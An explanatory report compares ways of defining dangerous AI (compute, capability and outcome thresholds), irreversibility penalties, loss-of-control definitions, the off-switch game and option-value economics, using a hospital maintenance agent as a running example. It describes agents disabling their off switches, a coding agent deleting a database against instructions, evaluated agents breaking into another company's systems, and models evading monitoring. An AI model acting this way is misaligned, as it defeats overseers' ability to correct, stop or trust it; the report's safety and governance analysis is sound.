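# Defining dangerous AI by irreversible effects or by capability thresholds

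## What does it mean to define dangerous AI by what it can do or by what it causes?

AI companies and governments need rules for deciding when an AI system is dangerous enough to require extra safeguards, a delay or a ban. These systems mostly run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Every such rule contains a trigger, a condition that obliges a developer or a government to act. Most triggers so far depend on what a model can do, usually judged by tests, or on how much computation went into training it. Another approach defines danger by effects: deaths, irreparable damage, or people losing control of a system. The two approaches agree about many systems but disagree about others, because several steps lie between the computers that train a model and the harm it may eventually do, and each definition is based on a different step.

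### From training compute to lasting harm

Suppose a network of eleven hospitals buys an AI agent to maintain its software. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can act on computers as well as answer questions. This one installs updates, moves patient records between servers, deletes old files and fixes faults overnight. The example is invented but realistic.

The agent's history starts with training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would take a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Compute matters because more of it has tended to lower a model's prediction error in a regular way, and lower error tends to come with greater ability.

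The next link is a capability, which is something the model is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. The hospital agent can write and run scripts, and perhaps find security holes that no human has noticed.

Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, and it can vary considerably between models of equal ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the work to other traits. In the hospital, two agents might be equally able to delete a folder, with neither able to tell whether it is an old copy or the live archive, but one stops to ask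 while the other guesses.

How much harm a guess can do depends on the access that the hospitals have given the agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three relevant features of a deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it is authorised to take. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinctions, and uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities within reach. For example, the hospital agent might be able to reach the backup servers that hold the scans surgeons use to plan operations, and be allowed to delete from them without a human's approval.

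The next link is an event, such as the agent mistaking the imaging archive for a stale duplicate and erasing it along with its backups. The event then causes harm. Operations are cancelled, a doctor misses a tumour because there is no earlier scan to compare, and a patient dies. The last link is whether anyone can undo the harm. In this report, "irreversible" means that the people affected cannot restore what they lost within a stated time and at a stated cost. If a contractor can reload a copy of the scans within a few days, the loss of the archive is reversible under most such limits, but the death is irreversible under all of them.

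Each link makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a very imperfect one, because risk also depends on factors such as how many malicious people want to use a model and how well society has prepared. Bengio and colleagues hold that the severe case of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system, requires capability, harmful propensity and an enabling environment together.

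### Which link each definition picks

A compute threshold classifies a model by how much computation went into training it, which is the first step in the chain from training to effects. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the authorities, test the model and report incidents, whatever the model is used for.

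A capability threshold defines dangerous AI by what a model can do. The standard example comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get such help from it.

An outcome criterion defines danger by the effects a system causes or may cause. A crude example is a rule that counts any AI system as dangerous once it has killed somebody.

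A risk threshold also concerns harm, but it sets a limit in advance on the probability and severity of that harm. Older industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues recount that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold can therefore apply to a system that has not yet harmed anyone, if someone can estimate the probability. Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates still highly unreliable for AI.

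Rules for the hospital agent could attach to any of these links:

| Kind of rule | Link in the chain | A version for the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training compute | The developer must notify a regulator if training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability threshold | Capability | If the model can break into hospital software unaided, nobody may install it without extra safeguards |
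| Limit on propensity | Propensity | The agent may not go live if it deletes data against instructions in more than one test in a thousand |
| Outcome criterion | Event, harm, reversibility | The agent counts as dangerous if it destroys records that the hospitals cannot restore within three days for under $1 million |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | The chance of such a loss must stay below one in ten thousand a year |

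Shutdown resistance, which is model behaviour that hinders people from stopping the model, fits more than one category. Testers can look for it in a laboratory as a propensity. If it happens while a hospital is using the model, it is also an event, and possibly the beginning of a loss of control.

People who write capability thresholds also consider outcomes. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six abilities that should trigger safeguards, chosen partly for the damage they could lead to. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The potential harm helps determine where the threshold is set, but whether a model has crossed it depends only on the model's abilities, so people can act before the harm occurs. Both approaches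 are therefore concerned with harm, and they disagree mostly about whether a model's abilities or their effects should oblige people to act.

### How one agent can get opposite verdicts

An AI passes a test for dangerous capabilities by doing badly at it. Suppose the hospital agent runs on a small, cheap model. Its developer tests whether the model can help with biological weapons, attack computer networks or automate AI research. It does very badly at all three, so it passes. The hospitals then give the agent administrator rights over everything, and it erases the imaging archive and the backups.

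Deleting files takes no rare ability. The disaster resulted from a poor guess and far too much access, and a test for weapons knowledge or hacking skill would have detected neither. Stix and colleagues mention a real and much milder case, in which an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. Assuming the scans are permanently lost, the hospital agent is clearly dangerous under the outcome criterion in the table, but not under the capability threshold.

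Now suppose that the hospitals replace it with a frontier model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in almost any software. This agent easily crosses the capability threshold. The hospitals' engineers confine it to an isolated copy of the network, where it proposes repairs that a human reviews and installs, and they keep the backups on machines it cannot reach. After two years, no records have been lost. A regulator who applies the capability threshold must still call this agent dangerous and demand safeguards, even though they are already in place, while a regulator who counts actual harm would find none to report.

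The second verdict is less certain if the outcome criterion covers what a system *may* cause, because somebody then has to decide which possibilities count. A new manager might give the agent the permissions that the old one withheld. Thieves might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it with no restrictions. The developer might sell the same model to a hospital with careless engineers. A finding about outcomes applies only to a model in a particular setting with particular permissions, whereas a finding about capability applies wherever the model is used. Researchers who estimate harm therefore tend to study whole systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, because most efforts to model risk would assess the system as a whole.

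### Three jobs for a definition

People may use a definition of dangerous AI to decide which systems to scrutinize before deployment, which to ban outright, or whom to blame after something has gone wrong. A criterion that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Scrutiny has to start early, and a false alarm imposes a relatively small burden, some tests and paperwork for a model that turns out to be harmless. A crude measure is therefore good enough if it is available in time. Developers can estimate training compute before they train the model, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check the figure. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter. They also insist that compute alone should generally not determine a model's final safeguards, since some high-compute models pose little danger and some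 low-compute models may pose a lot. In the hospital case, a compute threshold would let a regulator ask for test results months before the hospitals sign a contract. A regulator relying on a count of actual deaths would have no evidence at that stage.

Forbidding a system is a more serious step, and wrongly banning or wrongly allowing one can have serious consequences. Jackson and colleagues connect the idea of "red lines" for AI with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which all treat some risks as intolerable however well they are managed. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the red-lines debate in AI has largely concerned capabilities, with the burden on developers to show before release that a model lacks the forbidden ability. A ban can instead limit what a system has access to. *Just AI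 Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that rules set a system's permitted purposes and authority in advance, so that prohibition works through prior authorisation rather than punishment after an incident. Under that approach, a law might forbid any AI agent, whatever its capabilities, from holding deletion rights over patient records and their backups at the same time. Such a law would have saved the imaging archive, but it would not address a model that teaches novices to make nerve gas, because that danger comes from the ability itself.

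The difficulty of predicting harm matters much less when assigning blame, because the harm has already happened. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want the law to hold developers and owners of frontier AI accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. An outcome criterion is nearly indispensable for this, because a court needs a harm to attach liability to. In the hospital case, the court would ask what was lost, who granted the deletion rights and whether anybody had been warned. The number of training operations would not answer any of these questions, though capability tests might still be evidence of what the developer could have foreseen.

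Whether a definition works therefore depends on how it is used. "Destroys records that the hospitals cannot restore" is a usable standard for a lawsuit. It can serve as a condition for starting scrutiny before deployment only if someone first turns it into a forecast, which makes it a risk threshold that requires estimating a probability.

### Why the early rules chose capability and compute

The early company policies were if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. The AI company Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the promise to pause or delay whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. A week later, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published a general account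 of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks by mid-2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve published frameworks to assess in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Capability thresholds appealed partly for political reasons. METR hoped they would attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only where tests found something dangerous. There was also little other evidence to use, because the catastrophes that the policies addressed had not happened. Stelling and colleagues point out that where harm is irreversible, an industry cannot improve by learning from its accidents, as aviation did. Governments wanted something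 easier to check than capability, and compute was the obvious candidate. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU chose 10²⁵. Capability proved harder to measure than its advocates had expected. Looking back in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either.

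## What exactly are irreversibility, loss of control and resistance to shutdown?

Outcome criteria for AI usually refer to irreversible harm, loss of control or resistance to shutdown. People use all three terms loosely, so a regulator applying them would have to decide what to measure.

### Irreversible for whom, how soon and at what price

Strictly speaking, every act is irreversible. An agent that moves a file and then moves it back has still used electricity and added two lines to a log. Taken literally, a rule against irreversible acts would forbid everything an AI system could do. A rule against irreversible *harm* is better, but borderline cases are still difficult, since even a one-day delay to a patient's operation can't be undone.

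A rule can solve this problem by setting limits on the time and cost of restoration and stating who must do it. Suppose that the hospitals' own technicians cannot recover the erased imaging archive, but a specialist firm could do it in six weeks for $3 million. The loss is irreversible under a limit of three days and $1 million, but reversible under a rule that allows outside help, two months and $5 million. Neither limit suits everyone, since a surgeon who operates on Thursday needs the short one, while an insurer might accept the long one. The rule must also define what counts as restored, because recovering 99 percent of the scans does not help patients whose scans are among the missing 1 percent.

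Once those choices are made, the definition is easy to test, even before anything goes wrong. The hospitals can erase a copy of the archive, start a clock and see whether their staff can restore it.

### Relative reachability

A formal version comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to discourage needless damage without listing every kind of damage in advance. Their measure is the average, over all the states the world could be in, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been under some baseline:

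d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

- d is the penalty.
- sₜ is the state of the world at time t, after the agent has acted.
- s′ₜ is the baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in, for example if the agent had done nothing.
- S is the set of all possible states, |S| is how many there are, and Σₛ adds up the results for every state s in the set.
- R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x, a number between 0 and 1. It equals the expected value of γ raised to the power N, where N is the number of steps from x to y under the best available course of action. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ is exactly 1, then R is the best achievable probability of ever getting to y.
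- max(…, 0) keeps the losses and ignores the gains, so that making one state easier to reach cannot compensate for losing another.

The designers multiply this penalty by a weight and subtract the result from the agent's reward. With a sensible weight, an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the omelette earns more reward than the penalty takes away, but an agent crossing a room walks around the vase.

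Suppose the scans on a hospital server are either present or erased, and the server is either on or in standby, which gives four states. The agent can switch the server between on and standby at any time, and it can erase the scans. It erases them while the server is on. The baseline is that the agent did nothing, and γ is 1.

| State | Reachability from the baseline | After deletion, with a backup | After deletion, without a backup |
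|---|---|---|---|
| Scans present, server on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scans present, standby | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scans erased, server on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scans erased, standby | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | | **0** | **0.5** |

With a backup, the agent can reload the scans, so every state is as reachable as before and the penalty is 0. Without a backup, the reachability of two of the four states drops from 1 to 0, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

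The formula handles time reasonably well. If γ is 0.99 and reloading takes one step, the penalties become about 0.005 and 0.498, and a slower reload would increase them. But the formula leaves out money, so a state may be one step away and still very expensive to reach, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

It is also odd that R is calculated from what the *agent* could do, since someone else might do the restoring. A careful hospital would keep its backup on a machine that engineers can reach and the agent can't. If that is the only backup, the deletion scores 0.5 unless the model of the world includes the engineers reloading the scans.

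The score also doesn't depend on how much the scans matter. If they were replaced with an obsolete printer log, every number in the table would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but then a human is again deciding what counts as serious.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one toy world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed without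 the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both results. But this baseline fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. A law about harm "caused" by AI also needs a baseline and will run into similar cases.

### Attainable utility preservation

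Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other objectives, which they call auxiliary reward functions:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect for objective i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The objectives need not resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test world five were enough. Random objectives can work because breaking things interferes with most goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one.

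The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses, which matters for shutdown. If people would switch the agent off when it did nothing, then escaping shutdown improves its prospects on every objective, and a penalty for losses alone would miss this. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that compared agents against a world in which the agent never acted, those penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalised for change in either direction left it alone. However, counting gains also discourages useful improvements, and it doesn't always stop an agent from disabling its off switch. The simplest learned version of Turner and colleagues' agent still did so, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came two steps later.

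Neither measure works in the open world. Relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, plus a simulator to work out the baseline. Even a folder of fifty files, each present or absent, has 2⁵⁰ states, about a thousand trillion. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares. Attainable utility preservation needs no list of states, but the agent must learn how well it could do on each auxiliary objective from each situation. It must also know what would have happened if it had done nothing, including, for an agent on the internet, how strangers would have reacted.

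*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by accepting any scoring function in place of the learned values and adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent runs. The method provably limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is poorly suited to irreversible harm, because an agent could stay within it and still destroy one archive.

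### Does control have to be lost for good?

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether the term covers a brief lapse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies it to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wording, which matches that of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets no minimum duration. OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

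The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets a much higher bar. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition, which applies the practical definition of irreversibility to control. The same terms still need to be specified, because a cost that is extreme for a hospital may be trivial for a government.

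Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrate how much the two approaches differ with a coding agent that wiped a database against instructions. The incident arguably counts as loss of control under the EU's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not count under the safety report's wording, because regaining control was simple. They used the 2025 edition of the safety report, which included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether a difficult but possible recovery would qualify. The 2026 edition settles that point by including cases where regaining control is extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase, and covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

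Stix and colleagues would rather grade cases than draw a single line. They use two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping the process it has already set off. They then distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
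- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people can do it.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US assessment of national risks. Wiping the database did far less damage than that.

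Persistence is different from irreversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. If engineers halt the hospital agent after four seconds, the harm has almost no persistence, but the archive may still be permanently lost.

The grading is less solid than the accompanying graph suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then used the same damage estimate for both scales, reasoning that longer-lasting harm tends to cost more, so in practice they ranked the scenarios by a single number. The scheme has no natural place for a permanent but mild loss of control, although one is conceivable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes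 that even when regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be a catastrophe.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of this literature for never explaining what control is. It also argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining any. If a hundred malfunctioning agents flood the hospitals' network with requests until no command gets through, neither people nor the agents are in control.

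The broader definition is a better starting point for a test because people can check it under ordinary conditions. The hospitals could require that an engineer's order to stop, change task or accept an update take effect within a minute in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. If the agent falls short, they have lost control in that sense, and the time and money needed to regain it measure how serious the loss is. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also takes the broad view in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which counts control as lost once people can no longer depend on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel wrote this after agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped that incident, so it fits poorly with any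 definition that requires the loss of control to be permanent.

### Why a machine might disable its off switch

A system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarised the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent will do worse at almost any objective if it is switched off, so an agent that maximises its objective has a reason to resist shutdown.

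*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but does not know U.

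Suppose the hospital agent finds a folder that looks like a duplicate and estimates a 90 percent chance that it is one. Deleting a duplicate would benefit the hospitals by 10 units, and deleting the live archive would harm them by 40.

- Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an engineer who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the engineer stops the bad deletion and allows the good one.

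Waiting is better by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. By waiting, the robot learns about what the human wants from the human's decision, without losing anything.

The result weakens quickly once the human makes mistakes. If the engineer is right with probability q, whatever the folder contains, waiting is worth 9q − 4(1 − q), which exceeds 5 only when q is above about 69 percent. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure of the duplicate should wait only for an engineer who is right more than 99.6 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not have an off switch within the child's reach. Benavoli, Facchini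 and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirmed that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI system will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. A more confident system therefore has less reason to defer, even though its confidence may be mistaken.

The original paper modelled the robot's uncertainty as a bell curve and human error as a smooth function of the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those assumptions typically unrealistic and replaces them with a general solution, in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics of its beliefs and the human's errors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the set-up to many steps, and at each one the agent chooses whether to act or ask. The agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it no longer needs to be uncertain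 about what humans want.

The original theorem is reassuring only if the robot's goal is already to benefit the human. If the hospital agent's goal is to free as much disk space as possible, an engineer's veto can only reduce the amount it frees, so the theorem gives it no reason to wait.

Corrigibility is the broader property of letting people correct, modify or shut down a system without interfering. It is hard to build into an agent that pursues a goal of its own. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's objective so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The agent has a reason to disable the switch if shutdown scores lower than carrying on, and a reason to press the switch itself if shutdown scores higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that, at best, the agent becomes indifferent between the two. Indifference is a fragile basis for safety,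 since any small side benefit could tip the balance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) offers a more elaborate agent design, tests it in several toy universes and proves it corrigible in a broad range of others that satisfy stated conditions. But those proofs concern agents with an explicit objective that somebody wrote down, whereas current models get their behaviour from training and nobody can inspect them for an equivalent objective.

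### Being able to resist and tending to resist

A model's capability to resist shutdown and its propensity to do so require different tests. To measure capability, testers instruct the model to stay running by any means and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they give it an ordinary task, order it to stop halfway through and count how often it interferes with the shutdown, as several laboratory experiments have done. As a control, testers can issue the same order while the model is idle. If the order works then but fails when the model is busy, they can attribute the failure to the model's actions without deciding whether it "wanted" to survive.

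The Singapore Consensus treats the two as separate research questions, and describes evidence that current systems have limited abilities to undermine control and use them in certain scenarios. OpenAI's framework mixes the two, defining loss of control by what people can no longer do but grading the risk in three tiers written mostly as capabilities. At the top tier, the model is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of AI improving itself.

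In 2022, contributors to online forums tried to define dangerous AI by uncontrollability. One proposal defined an AI as uncontrollable if it could get around nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or limit its influence, and so get the outcome it aims for despite everything people do to stop it. The useful insight was that this doesn't require human-level general intelligence, only enough skill to beat the opponents actually present. A companion piece on what a global ban on dangerous AI should say deliberately left internet access off its list of relevant features, on the grounds that dynamite is dangerous even with no match nearby. A critic replied that dynamite has its explosive power from the start, whereas a learning system acquires its power through contact with the world.

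Although it was discussed in terms of control, the proposed definition was a capability threshold. It depended on what an AI *could* do to people who opposed it, and the only conclusive test would have been to set the AI against them. Its advocates left measurement to later research. The dynamite argument also has a weakness, because it doesn't count precautions such as a hospital keeping an agent away from its backups.

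### The three properties come apart

The hospital agent that erases the imaging archive may stop within a second when an engineer notices and orders it to. In that case there was no resistance to shutdown and arguably no loss of control, but the scans are gone and a patient may die. A good off switch limits further harm but can't undo what the system did before anyone used it.

The gridworld agents that disabled their off switches are the opposite case. They literally resisted shutdown, but then they only moved to a goal square in a simulation, which harmed no one. They would violate a ban on shutdown resistance but not a ban on irreversible harm.

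People can also lose control without irreversibility or resistance to shutdown. Suppose the only engineer with the password to the hospital agent's control panel is on an eleven-hour flight. Until the engineer lands, nobody can direct, modify or stop the agent, which keeps installing routine updates and does nothing to keep anyone out. The hospitals then regain control with a phone call.

Resistance to shutdown makes irreversible effects and loss of control more likely, since an agent that blocks its off switch has more time to do damage and is harder to bring back under control. But a safety test for one of these properties can't replace tests for the others. If the hospitals press the off switch a thousand times and it works every time, they have good evidence that shutdown works, but they still don't know whether they could restore the scans.

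## Why treat harm that cannot be undone as a danger of its own kind?

An irreversible decision prevents people from acting on what they learn afterwards, and this loss is easy to leave out of a calculation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this point about nature conservation, and another economist, Claude Henry, published a similar argument in the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, officials must either keep a redwood forest for visitors or open it to clear-cut logging, without knowing how much people will value the forest in future. If they keep it and later find that the timber matters more, they can still cut it down, but they cannot restore a forest they regret cutting.

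Logging therefore removes an option as well as trees, and the officials should count the loss of that option against logging even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping such an option open quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where people are uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and they will learn something by waiting.

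### A worked example

Suppose the eleven hospitals can install an AI agent now or wait a year. Installing it now gains them 10 units in the first year. In the second year, it has a 90 percent chance of gaining them another 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing them 120. Researchers will know which by the end of the first year.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Install now, with no way back | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 | 7 |
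| Wait, learn, and install only if safe | 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Install now, and remove if unsafe | 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 19 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0, because installing blind in the second year is worth 9 − 12 = −3 | 0 |

An administrator who forgets about the researchers will compare 7 for installing the agent with 0 for waiting, and install it. With the researchers' learning included, waiting is worth 9 and is the better choice. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is also 9. If the forgetful administrator subtracts it from the 7, installing is worth −2, less than the 0 for waiting, which corrects the mistake. The value of information in the whole decision is only 2, because learning improves the hospitals' best plan from 7 to 9. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that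 the option value and the value of information are different quantities.

The gap between 7 and 19 is the best argument for a rule that treats irreversibility separately. The agent is the same in both cases, so it would get the same result on every capability test, and it is equally likely to be unsafe. But the hospitals should be willing to give up as much as 12 units to be able to remove it, or 10 if they can also wait.

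This holds only if they can remove the agent before the loss happens. Uninstalling it afterwards leaves the value at 7.

The example doesn't support waiting in every case. Waiting gives up a gain of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 12, so it is only slightly better. If the chance of the loss were below one in twelve, the hospitals should install the agent at once, even if they could not undo the decision.

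### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone cuts down the forest. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a forest but only partly true of AI. Researchers can study a model in a laboratory while the hospitals wait, but some faults appear only when real staff use it on real records. If *all* the information came from use, the hospitals would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting would then be worth 0, and installing the agent, worth 7, would be the right choice.

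A pilot is often better than either. Suppose one of the eleven hospitals installs the agent irreversibly, and gains and losses are proportional to the number of hospitals. The pilot gains 10/11 in the first year and has an expected loss of 12/11 in the second. If it reveals whether the agent is safe, the plan is worth about 8.8, nearly as much as waiting for free information. Hanemann noted in 1989 that some standard conclusions need changing when development can be partial. But a pilot works only if one hospital is enough to reveal the danger and the harm stays there. An agent that can copy itself to other networks may spread beyond that hospital.

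If the researchers miss a fraction m of dangerous agents, waiting is worth 9 − 12m, which is more than 7 only if they catch more than five in six. The case for delaying a model to test it therefore depends on the tests being fairly good.

Arrow and Fisher's officials also controlled the forest, so their waiting preserved it. An AI developer that waits may see a rival release an equally dangerous system. If the developer cares about harm to everyone and the rival's release would cause the same loss, waiting is worth less than 7 when the chance of that release is above one in six. This makes holding back alone less attractive, but it is a good reason for a rule that binds all developers.

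### From economics to law

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this reasoning into a legal principle, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Under this principle, when regulators face an irreversible loss and don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay something to keep their options open.

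American law already contained parts of the idea. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. Some appeals courts also presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, so a judge should normally stop a project whose environmental study was inadequate. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption in 1987 and said judges should weigh the harms on each side, though it added that money can seldom make up for environmental damage.

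Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave a subtler reason for stopping such projects early. Officials are less likely to abandon a project once they have started building it, so the damage begins when they commit to it without the information, perhaps long before anyone cuts down a tree. The same could easily happen with the hospital agent. Once the hospitals have cancelled their old maintenance contract and retrained their staff, it will take a much worse test result to change their minds than it would have before.

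Sunstein also gives a second meaning of irreversibility, unrelated to learning. Some things, such as a species or a child, have no substitute, and a payment of equal market value doesn't replace them. Sunstein accepts that people still make trade-offs involving such things, and that this meaning yields no particular rule. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether compensation was enough. This is a problem for any policy that lets developers deploy freely and pay for the damage afterwards.

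### Two objections

Sunstein also criticizes the principle, partly because caution can be irreversible too. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks, and the country can't recover the money it spends on new equipment. In one American case, a ban on using a logging road would have kept foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection could have spread through national forests. Delaying a diagnostic AI system by a year could cause deaths that are as irreversible as those caused by a carelessly built one.

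*Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, replies that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. Its example is saving energy instead of drilling for oil offshore, which avoids a possible catastrophe at no appreciable risk. Some AI precautions are similar, such as keeping a hospital's backups on a machine that the agent can't reach, which costs little and endangers nobody. But holding back a useful medical model for five years carries a real risk of its own, so the reply doesn't help there.

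The same arithmetic works in both cases because it already includes the losses from delay. If the agent would gain 13 units in its first year instead of 10, installing it irreversibly would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 9, so the hospitals shouldn't wait. The objection therefore refutes any rule that requires delay whenever something irreversible might happen, but not a rule that requires people to count lost options on both sides.

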